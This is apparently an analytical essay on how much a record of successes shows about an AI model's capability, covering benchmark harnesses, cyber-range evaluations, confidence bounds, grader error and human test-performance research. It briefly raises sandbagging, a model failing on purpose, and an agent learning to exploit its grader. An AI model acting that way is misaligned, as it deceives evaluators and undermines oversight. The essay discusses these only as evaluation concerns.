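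But training can also create abilities, and it is hard to tell creating an ability from revealing one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability by the model's chance of solving each particular problem. Below about 2.3% the model counts as incapable, and from 12.5% it counts as capable, with a transitional range in between. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance for the whole problem becomes $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

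Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, even though the model could already do every step some of the time. They trained models only on single operations in artificial systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Someone who accepts the fine-tuning definition could conclude from the same results that the models had the capability all along, provided that the training counts as "small".

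Capability can also mean that the model would do the task *if that served its goals*. This definition is useful for thinking about sandbagging, because by this definition a model that fails on purpose still has the capability. It might also be needed for the model whose sums are always one too low. If that model works out the right answer and then subtracts one, it can add, but it fails the behavioural test for addition. The definition's weakness is that a model may not have stable goals, or may have goals that nobody knows.

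Finally, one can say that a model has a capability if it *computes the relevant function over a stated range of inputs*. If $f$ is the function the model computes, $g$ is the correct function and $A$ is the range, the claim is that $f|_A\approx g$. An example is "It adds integers of up to four digits." Such a claim specifies exactly where the capability is supposed to end, but nobody can write down the correct function for fixing bugs in commercial software, or list all the inputs.

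The table below compares what one deployment result proves under each definition, assuming the grader was right and the model did the work.

| The model has the capability if... | One success proves | One failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| it would reliably succeed if it tried (Harding and Sharadin's definition) | Little by itself. It is evidence if the output was an attempt, but reliability takes many queries. | Nothing if the model wasn't trying. Otherwise, that it is not perfectly reliable in these conditions. |
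| some prompt yields success | The capability for that task, even if the success was a fluke | That this prompt failed on this attempt |
| a little fine-tuning would yield success | The capability for that task, unless it was a fluke | Almost nothing, because nobody has fine-tuned the model for the task |
| it would do the task if that served its goals | The capability for that task, unless it was a fluke | Nothing, unless success would have served its goals |
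| it computes the function over a stated range | That it is right for one input | That the claim is false, if it allows no exceptions |

Success is stronger evidence than failure if *some* prompt or *some* training is enough for a model to count as having a capability. If the claim is about *every* input in a range, failure is stronger evidence than success. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success across queries under some set of conditions, so a single result can't show whether a model has the capability or lacks it. People who call a success a lower bound are relying on "some", but handing a model a whole class of work usually requires something closer to "every".

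### Competence and performance

In linguistics, Chomsky distinguished having an ability (competence) from showing it (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim", so her mistake is one of performance. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language. Competence is narrower than capability under stated conditions, because it is supposed to stay the same when the conditions change.

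Firestone, a psychologist, argues that people who compare humans with machines should do what psychologists do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers had infants watch puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Removing the need to use their hands revealed knowledge that their ordinary behaviour had hidden.

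Removing an obstacle can also confirm a real difference in competence. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master grammar in sign language is much better evidence that he lacked the competence than his failure to speak would have been.

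Firestone finds both patterns in machines. Some image classifiers seem to make a bizarre mistake when they label a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people similar lists, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In another study, nine image classifiers of the time performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to tell whether two objects were touching. Neither low visual acuity nor a restricted choice of answers explains that failure, so Firestone thinks it reflects a deeper limitation.

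These cases also help with the worry that someone determined to defend a claim of competence can blame any failure on some obstacle. That explanation becomes testable when the defender names the obstacle and somebody removes it. If performance doesn't improve, the obstacle doesn't explain the failure.

Success needs the same scrutiny, because two systems can perform equally well for different reasons. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Simple rules, such as answering yes whenever the sentences shared enough words, explained much of its success. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its correct answers were poor evidence that it could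 reason about causes.

In deployment, a shortcut can go unnoticed as long as it works on the cases that come up. Suppose an auctioneer employs Kevin and shows him only vases he has already memorised. Kevin will do the job well, and Harding and Sharadin accept that he has the ability to detect forgeries *in that job*, but they deny that he has the general ability. The auctioneer can't tell from the records whether Kevin has the general ability until somebody brings in a vase that Kevin hasn't seen.

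### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Scores compare a model's efficiency with a human baseline, so neither figure is the share of games that Astra won.

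The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, with 62.7% at "max" and 99.9% at "high". At "max", Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the other harness. At "high", it scored 99.9% and 54.8%. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The harness therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead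 of averaging several.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

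Both numbers primarily describe a system, the model together with its harness, because the Standard harness also determines what information Astra has at each turn. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly attributes the difference to the software around Astra. But the same parameters produced the moves in both tests, and the Provider Adapter preserves and condenses what happened earlier in the game without providing instructions for winning.

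On Harding and Sharadin's account, the higher score is therefore the better evidence of what Astra itself can do. It shows that under some background conditions the model almost always succeeds. The lower score is more like Kevin's record in a dark room. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to argue that the Provider Adapter is complex enough to create a new model, or that Astra's successes weren't really attempts at the games.

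The other definitions give different answers:

- If the question is whether *some prompt* would work with the Standard harness, 62.7% is only a lower bound. A prompt that led Astra to keep better notes might raise it.
- Neither score shows what *a little fine-tuning* would achieve with the Standard harness, because ARC Prize didn't train the model.
- *Goals* are an unlikely explanation of the gap. Astra can't consult reasoning that the harness has thrown away, however useful winning would be to it.
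- If capability means *computing a function over a range of inputs*, the scores don't conflict. Astra's core function received different inputs in the two tests, since only the Provider Adapter supplied its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games under those conditions. Harding and Sharadin would dispute that equal terms are fair, because the same conditions can hamper one model more than another. They recommend comparing each model in the conditions that suit it best, but engineers may build part of the solution into those conditions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so its success on the familiar game was largely due to the people who wrote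 the harness.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, suggests excluding harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that are available to every customer. This is a sensible way to keep human solutions out of the score, but what counts as part of the model can still change. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how chain-of-thought reasoning began as an outside harness around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as part of its o1 model.

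The useful score for someone using Astra is the one measured under conditions like their own. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex. A company that connects Astra to its own software without those settings could get much weaker results on long tasks from the same model.

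## How much capability a record of successes supports

The software company counted 40 accepted fixes in 100 attempts, but it wants to know the rate at which the agent will succeed on similar work. The count can mislead because of luck, unreported attempts, or grading mistakes. Luck is easiest to study where testers controlled the attempts and reported all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected database, which involves stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber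 capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

### A lower bound on the success rate

Suppose that every run has the same probability $p$ of success and that no run affects another. Three successes in ten runs suggest that $p$ is around 30%, but a model with a lower $p$ could also have succeeded three times by luck. To get a lower bound, we find the value of $p$ below which three or more successes in ten runs would be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less.

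1. The chance that all ten runs fail is $(1-p)^{10}$.
2. The chance of exactly one success is $10p(1-p)^9$, because any of the ten runs could be the successful one.
3. The chance of exactly two successes is $45p^2(1-p)^8$, because there are 45 ways to pick two runs out of ten.
4. Whatever probability remains is the chance of three or more successes. Setting it to 5% gives the bound:

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^9-45p^2(1-p)^8=0.05$$

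If $p$ were 5%, the left side would be about 1%, so three successes would be very surprising. If $p$ were 20%, it would be 32%, and three successes would not be surprising. The two sides are equal when $p$ is about 8.7%. Three completed runs out of ten therefore support a success rate of at least about 9%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for six out of ten gives a lower bound of about 30%.

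This is the lower end of an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends the upper end of the same interval for reporting how often a model produces harmful output.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound. If testers used this method for many models, at most one bound in twenty would be higher than the model's true success rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that Mythos Preview's success rate is above 8.7%, because that probability would also depend on what one believed before the test.

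| Record | Observed rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 8.7% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 15% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 32% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 78% |

With only ten runs, a single result can change the lower bound on a model's success rate a lot. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 out of 10 runs on The Last Ones. AISI later reported 3 out of 10, which more than doubles the bound.

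The two Mythos Preview results came from different versions of the model, so there may be no single $p$ to estimate by combining them into 9 out of 20. The counts alone don't prove that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version couldn't do, and this is some further evidence that it is better.

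The calculation also depends on what counts as one trial. In the April runs, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or about 220 out of 320. Treating each step as a separate trial would give a lower bound of about 64%, but the steps aren't independent, because an agent that gets stuck on one may never attempt the next. The bound would also apply to single steps, while what matters to an attacker is completing all 32. Kaur gives a similar warning about an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous replies. The whole exchange is one trial, and repeating it means starting again with nothing carried over.

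Even a perfect record doesn't show that a model's success rate is 100%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. A model with success rate $p$ succeeds in all 12 runs with probability $p^{12}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 78%.

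GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The lower bound on its success rate is 76% if we leave that run out and 66% if we count it as a failure. Leaving it out is fair as long as the fault had nothing to do with what the agent was doing. In ordinary work this can be hard to tell, since an agent may crash the machine it is working on.

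### One success and the attempts behind it

If a model succeeds at a task on its only attempt, the chance of that result was its success rate, $p$, so the 95% lower confidence bound on $p$ is 5%. This is a weak conclusion, because a model that fails 19 times out of 20 would produce the same record one time in 20.

One success in $n$ attempts supports even less. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

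$$p_{\text{low}}=1-0.95^{1/n}\approx\frac{0.05}{n}$$

For one success in 100 attempts, the bound is about 0.05%. It is the same whether the user planned 100 attempts or kept trying until one worked, because the chance of a success within 100 attempts is the same. But the user has to report all 100, because a reader who doesn't know how many attempts there were can conclude only that $p$ is above zero.

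Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each try. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so 100 tries yield at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 tries do so 95% of the time. Someone who sees only the success, and takes it for the only attempt, will calculate a one-sided 95% confidence lower bound of 5% on the success rate, five times the true rate.

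Posted successes can make a model look more reliable than it is, even when every post is accurate. If 100 people each try a task once, one of them may succeed and post the result, while the other 99 don't think their failures are worth posting. Anyone who reads only the posts will see a model that succeeds every time.

Reporting several attempts doesn't solve the problem if someone selects which group of attempts to report. A model with a success rate of 8.7% has only a 5% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten runs. But if ten teams do ten runs each, and the company publishes the best team's result, the chance that the published result is at least 3 out of 10 is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

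### At least once, or every time

Even with a known success rate, whether a model is good enough depends on how many of its attempts have to work. In $k$ independent tries:

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k\qquad P(\text{all succeed})=p^k$$

A model that succeeds on 30% of tries has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 6 in a million chance of succeeding all ten times. Even with a 95% success rate, a model has only a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure.

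Succeeding once is enough for someone who can retry cheaply and recognise a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that this describes many cyberattackers, and suggests reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. On one of the company's tests, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 a run, a success cost $224 on average. On another test, a model with a success rate of 4.16% cost $965 per success. Irregular says such tasks should count as practically solved, except when an attacker can't risk having a failed attempt detected.

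A company that sends an agent's patches straight to customers needs a high success rate, because every bad patch does damage. If a reviewer checks the patches first, the company can use an agent that succeeds less often, but it then depends on the reviewer to tell good patches from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues set their threshold for capability at a 12.5% success rate. They chose it because a model with that rate would average one success in eight tries, although its chance of getting at least one is only 66%. By this standard, Mythos Preview's 3 completed attacks out of 10 are not enough to show, at 95% confidence, that it was capable of the attack, but the newer version's 6 out of 10 are.

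The formula for the chance of at least one success can also give a wrong answer when someone applies it to an average success rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing one kind of bug on each try and no chance of fixing another kind, and the two kinds are equally common. Ten tries per bug would fix almost all of the first kind and none of the second, or about half of the bugs overall. Applying the formula to the agent's average success rate of 25% would instead give a 94% chance of fixing any given bug within ten tries. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake by applying the formula to each problem before averaging.

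Published results sometimes leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses for each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one was enough for a prompt to count, the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20. A user who receives a single response would want to know the rate per response.

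### Correcting for a fallible grader

Success on Zero Energy meant recovering the password hash of a particular administrator account, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). There is therefore little doubt about whether the agent succeeded. The company with the bug reports can judge fixes only by its tests and its reviewer, and some of the fixes they accepted may be wrong.

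Let $a$ be the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and $p$ the share that truly succeed. Let $s$ be the share of true successes that the grader accepts. The *false acceptance rate* $f$ is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Accepted attempts are either true successes that the grader recognised or failures that got past it:

$$a=ps+(1-p)f$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $a-f=p(s-f)$. As long as the grader accepts true successes more often than failures, we can divide by $s-f$:

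$$p=\frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

The company knows that $a$ is 40%, but it may not know $s$. If $a$ is greater than $f$, then $p$ is lowest when the denominator is largest, which happens at $s=1$. This makes sense, because a grader that wrongly rejects good fixes has hidden some successes among the 60 rejections. If $s=1$, there are no hidden successes to add. The lower bound is therefore

$$p\geq\frac{a-f}{1-f}$$

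This bound falls as $f$ rises, so the company should use the highest false acceptance rate it considers plausible. If $f$ is at most 15%, then $p$ is at least $(0.40-0.15)/(1-0.15)$, or about 29%. For example, if the agent fixed 29.4 bugs out of 100, and the grader accepted all of those fixes along with 15% of the other 70.6 attempts, or 10.6, the record would show 40 successes. If $f$ could be as high as 40%, the lower bound would be zero, because an agent that fixed nothing could have produced the same record.

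So far we have treated 40% as the true acceptance rate, but it comes from only 100 attempts. The exact lower bound for 40 out of 100 is about 31.7%. Putting that into the formula in place of 40% gives

$$p\geq\frac{0.317-0.15}{1-0.15}\approx0.20$$

The record of 40 accepted fixes therefore supports a true success rate of at least about 20%. This depends on several assumptions:

- *The record is complete and representative.* The 100 attempts are all the attempts, and the bugs are like a random sample of the work that the claim covers.
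- *The attempts are independent.* Bugs in the same program may be easy or hard for the same reason. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. If the bugs come from ten programs with ten bugs each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the 100 attempts are worth only about 53. The lower bound then drops to roughly 16%. Kaur describes this shortcut as an approximation and prefers a model that represents the grouping directly.
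- *The limit on $f$ is right for this agent.* The company could estimate $f$ by giving the grader patches that it knows are bad. If the grader accepted 9 out of 100, the upper bound on $f$ would be about 15%. But that upper bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the company could claim only 90% confidence in the final result. The test patches also have to be as convincing as the agent's own failures, which they may not be if the agent has learned to exploit the grader.

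More accepted fixes, however many, cannot show that the limit on $f$ was too low. To find that out, someone has to check a sample of the fixes by a better method.

### How strongly a success favours capability

A confidence bound doesn't tell us how far to change our minds. For that, we can use a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how likely the evidence is if the model has the capability with how likely it is if the model lacks it:

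$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{capable})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{not capable})}$$

Our new odds that the model has the capability should be our prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Kaur applies this to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. She is mainly concerned with what it shows when testers find nothing, but the same method works for successes. Suppose "capable" means that the agent truly fixes 30% of bugs like these, and "not capable" means that it fixes none. Suppose also that the grader accepts every true fix and 15% of failures. A capable agent then gets an accepted result with probability $0.30+0.70\times0.15=0.405$, and an incapable one with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio for one accepted result is $0.405/0.15=2.7$. A manager who began with even odds should then put the probability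 that the agent is capable at 73%.

A rejected attempt has a ratio of $0.595/0.85=0.7$, which would lower the same manager's confidence from 50% to 41%. Success is stronger evidence than failure here because even a capable agent fails most of the time, and an incapable one rarely gets a fix accepted.

For the full record of 40 acceptances and 60 rejections, the ratio is $2.7^{40}\times0.7^{60}$, or about 90 million. Nobody should be that confident, because the calculation assumes a false acceptance rate of 15%, and the chance that the true rate is much higher is far greater than one in 90 million. With a record this long, uncertainty about the grader matters much more than luck.

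The success rate alone can't show how strong the evidence is. In one of Kaur's examples, a testing procedure finds harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the procedure instead gives a positive result for 85% of safe models, the ratio is only about 1.06. Similarly, if a reviewer approves nearly everything, an agent's excellent record is almost no evidence of what it can do.

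Kaur also considers whether a model can produce a certain output at all. If the procedure has a false-positive probability of $\varepsilon$, she gives a reproduced finding a likelihood ratio of $1/\varepsilon$, which is 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. This assumes that a capable model would always produce the finding. If it would do so only 30% of the time, the ratio is $0.3/0.05=6$. Reproducing a result helps only if the second check could catch the first one's mistake, because running the same faulty test on the same patch will give the same wrong answer.

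A record that includes a success can still be evidence against a claim about how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model's success rate is either 5% or 10%, and it succeeds once in 100 attempts. That result is about 100 times more likely if the rate is 5%. The one success shows that the model can do the task at least occasionally, but the 99 failures are strong evidence for the lower rate.

To estimate the denominator of the ratio, testers need to know how often a model without the capability would appear to succeed. Testing an older model can help. Help Net Security reports that on Zero Energy, a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, so if Sol could use the same route, the mistake can't have made the task easy for every model.

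### The tasks that people assign

These calculations apply to tasks like the ones in the record. In deployment, users rather than testers choose the tasks, and they tend to assign work they expect the model to complete. An engineer may give the agent the bug reports that seem straightforward and keep the others.

Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on how often a model causes harm on another set, unless there is some reason to think that the two sets are related. The same is true of success. Suppose the company has 1,000 bugs and its engineers choose 100 of them for the agent. If $w$ is the share of bugs they assign, the agent's success rate over all the bugs is

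$$p_{\text{all}}=w\,p_{\text{assigned}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{other}}\geq w\,p_{\text{assigned}}$$

If $w$ is 10% and the lower bound on the success rate for bugs like those assigned is 20%, the record supports a success rate of only about 2% across all 1,000 bugs. The agent might do much better, but nobody has tried it on the other 900.

Users can also make a model appear to improve by changing which tasks they give it. Suppose an agent fixes 80% of simple bugs and 10% of complicated ones. If engineers assign it equal numbers of each, it fixes 45% overall. After a few months, they have learned what it is good at, and nine out of ten bugs they assign are simple. It now fixes 73%, although the agent has not changed. Conversely, if engineers give the agent only bugs they could not fix themselves, its record will understate how well it would do on the rest.

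Careful testers state which tasks their claims cover. AISI says its estimates of how long a cyber task a model can complete apply only to tasks similar to those in its test suite. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", a claim that needs a similar condition. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security adds that the network was small, ran entirely on the company's own premises and had no real users. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes support a success rate of at least 78% on that network, with the faulty router, but they don't set a floor for attacks on a bank.

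The software company could give the agent a random sample of all its bugs, including some that its engineers would never have chosen, to get a lower bound on the share of all its bugs that the agent can fix.

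## How ability is inferred from human performance

Employers and teachers infer ability from performance. Psychologists and economists have tested these inferences in experiments and found that rewards can bring out people's ability, interfere with it, or make it look greater than it is. Their work also helps explain why one success often supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model.

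### What people can do and what they usually do

*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) credits the psychologist Lee Cronbach with sorting the tests that employers use to choose staff into two groups. Tests of *maximum performance*, such as an arithmetic test, encourage candidates to earn the best score they can. Tests of *typical performance* are meant to show what people do from day to day. Almost any applicant can be polite in an interview, but Cronbach thought the real test was whether she stayed polite at work when she wasn't "on her best behaviour".

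In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli applied this distinction to performance at work. On their account, people show their maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. They show their typical performance when they aren't thinking about evaluation, nobody has told them to do their best, and the work goes on for weeks or months. Most jobs fall between these extremes.

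*Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* covered 1,370 supermarket cashiers. The researchers measured typical speed from checkout records of how many items each cashier processed per minute on ordinary shifts. They measured maximum speed by asking the cashiers to do their best and timing them as they checked out standard trolleys of groceries. The correlation between the two speeds was about 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in typical speed that maximum speed accounted for, which was about 2% among new cashiers and 10% among experienced ones.

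Measurement error may explain some of the low correlation. A few trolleys measure speed less reliably than weeks of records do, and unreliable measures lower a correlation. According to Klehe and Latham, Sackett himself concluded in 2007 that few studies had compared the two kinds of performance on equal terms. Later studies, taken together, suggest a correlation of about 0.4, at which many people would still do well in one setting but not in the other.

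The usual explanation is that performance depends on ability and motivation, and a short, supervised test makes everyone try hard, so the remaining differences between people should mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this in *Working Hard and Working Smart* by having 138 people look up the prices of computer equipment on two shops' websites for an hour and a half. They deliberately chose a tedious task and blocked the sites' quick-search function. Eight other volunteers left before the end. Under maximum conditions, people put in more effort, and their performance depended less on how hard they were trying and more on their knowledge and skill.

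Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork. Ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, but motivation predicted only typical performance.

Even a long record of ordinary work can therefore understate what someone can do, and so can the best result in that record. Klehe and Latham object to studies that treat a person's highest score under typical conditions as a measure of maximum performance. A cashier's fastest ordinary hour may have been one when the customers' trolleys were easy to scan, and she may not have been trying particularly hard even then.

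### Rewards that bring out effort

If ordinary conditions hide some of people's ability, a reward for doing well should reveal it. In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011) pooled experiments in which researchers randomly chose some people to be rewarded for their performance on an IQ test. Across 46 samples totaling about 2,000 people, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs, but only 0.26 in those with above-average IQs. If these figures are right, it is hard to get a high score without both effort and ability, so a low score may just mean that someone didn't try.

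The average is probably too high. Some of the largest effects came from research by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist who pleaded guilty in 1988 to charges over false reports of his drug research. The case wasn't about his work on IQ tests, but it makes that work hard to trust. *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) reports three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults. Their combined effect was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and none was statistically significant individually. Adults who volunteer for a study may already be trying fairly hard, so the effect could be larger among bored schoolchildren.

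Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, tested rewards on school students in Shanghai and the United States. The students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers gave some of the American students $25 in one-dollar bills and told them they would lose a dollar for each wrong or blank answer. Some of the Shanghai students received a similar offer in Chinese currency.

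The American students who stood to lose money attempted more questions and got more of them right. The researchers estimated that a gain of this size across the country would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 PISA mathematics rankings, though that is a large extrapolation from a few schools. The students heard about the money too late to learn any more mathematics, so those who did better because of it must already have had the ability to do so.

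The offer made no clear difference in Shanghai. Perhaps the students there were already doing their best, which is how the researchers interpret the result. But a reward can also fail because it is too small or because the person doesn't know what to do differently.

### When high stakes make people worse

Raising the reward further doesn't always improve performance. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues paid 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested skills such as memory and concentration. Each player could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, depending on their group. Someone in the 400-rupee group who did very well in all six games would win roughly what a local person spent in half a year. The 4-rupee and 40-rupee groups did about equally well, and the 400-rupee group did worst.

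A second experiment, with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests when this happens. In one task, the students pressed two keys alternately as fast as possible. In the other, they searched grids for numbers that added up to a given total. When the maximum payment rose from $30 to $300, they pressed the keys faster but did worse on the grids. A large reward seems to help with tasks that mainly take effort and hurt with tasks that take careful attention, perhaps because people start worrying about the money. Only 24 students took part, so the experiment is better evidence that pressure can hurt performance than of how often it does.

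These results complicate the idea of maximum performance. The conditions that Sackett and his colleagues described make people try hard, but people trying their hardest may do worse than they would under less pressure. An employer who sees an applicant fail an important test shouldn't conclude that the task is beyond her, even if she had every reason to try hard. Her score, if genuine, is still a lower bound on her ability.

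### Scores that rise without the skill

High stakes also give people a reason to produce scores that aren't genuine. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who had tampered with their pupils' tests in Chicago's elementary schools, where low scores could bring penalties for pupils and schools. The two economists searched for classes with two features:

1. *Scores rose sharply and then fell back.* Pupils who really learn a lot in one year keep most of it the next year, but a teacher's corrections don't stay with the pupils.
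2. *The answers formed suspicious patterns.* Many pupils in the class might give the same answers to the same run of questions, for example, or get hard questions right after missing easy ones.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. They were able to test their method in 2002, when the Chicago schools retested some classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in classes where they suspected cheating, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept most of their gains.

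In the suspected classes, the original scores weren't a lower bound on what the pupils could do, because the pupils hadn't produced all the answers. A manager who saw only the average scores couldn't have distinguished these classes from those with very good teachers.

Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. In the first year of the new test, third-graders' average mathematics score dropped by about half a school year. Over the next few years it returned to its earlier level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils and found that scores on it had fallen by about half a school year.

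If pupils had become better at mathematics in general, they should have done at least as well as before on the old test. Instead, teachers seem to have learned what was on the new test and spent their lessons on it. The pupils could answer the new test's questions, but they hadn't improved as broadly as parents and officials assumed. Similarly, in Kentucky in the early 1990s, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state's own test, which determined rewards for schools, but didn't rise at all on a national test with no such rewards.

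Repeating the same kind of test under supervision, as in Chicago, shows whether the pupils can do it themselves, while giving a different test of the same subject, as in the other places, shows whether they can do anything beyond that kind of test.

### Why one human success supports so much

Despite these problems, people often generalise well from a single success. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues told 224 participants whether somebody had solved a particular mental arithmetic problem within 30 seconds, then asked them to predict which of 14 other problems the same person would solve. The participants also attempted all 15 problems themselves, so the researchers could work out, for example, what share of those who solved problem 3 also solved problem 8. The participants' average predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in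 these shares. Even the participants worst at arithmetic predicted almost as well as the rest.

The researchers compared the predictions with a model in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between a person's skill, $\theta$, and the problem's difficulty, $\beta$:

$$P(\text{success})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-\beta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

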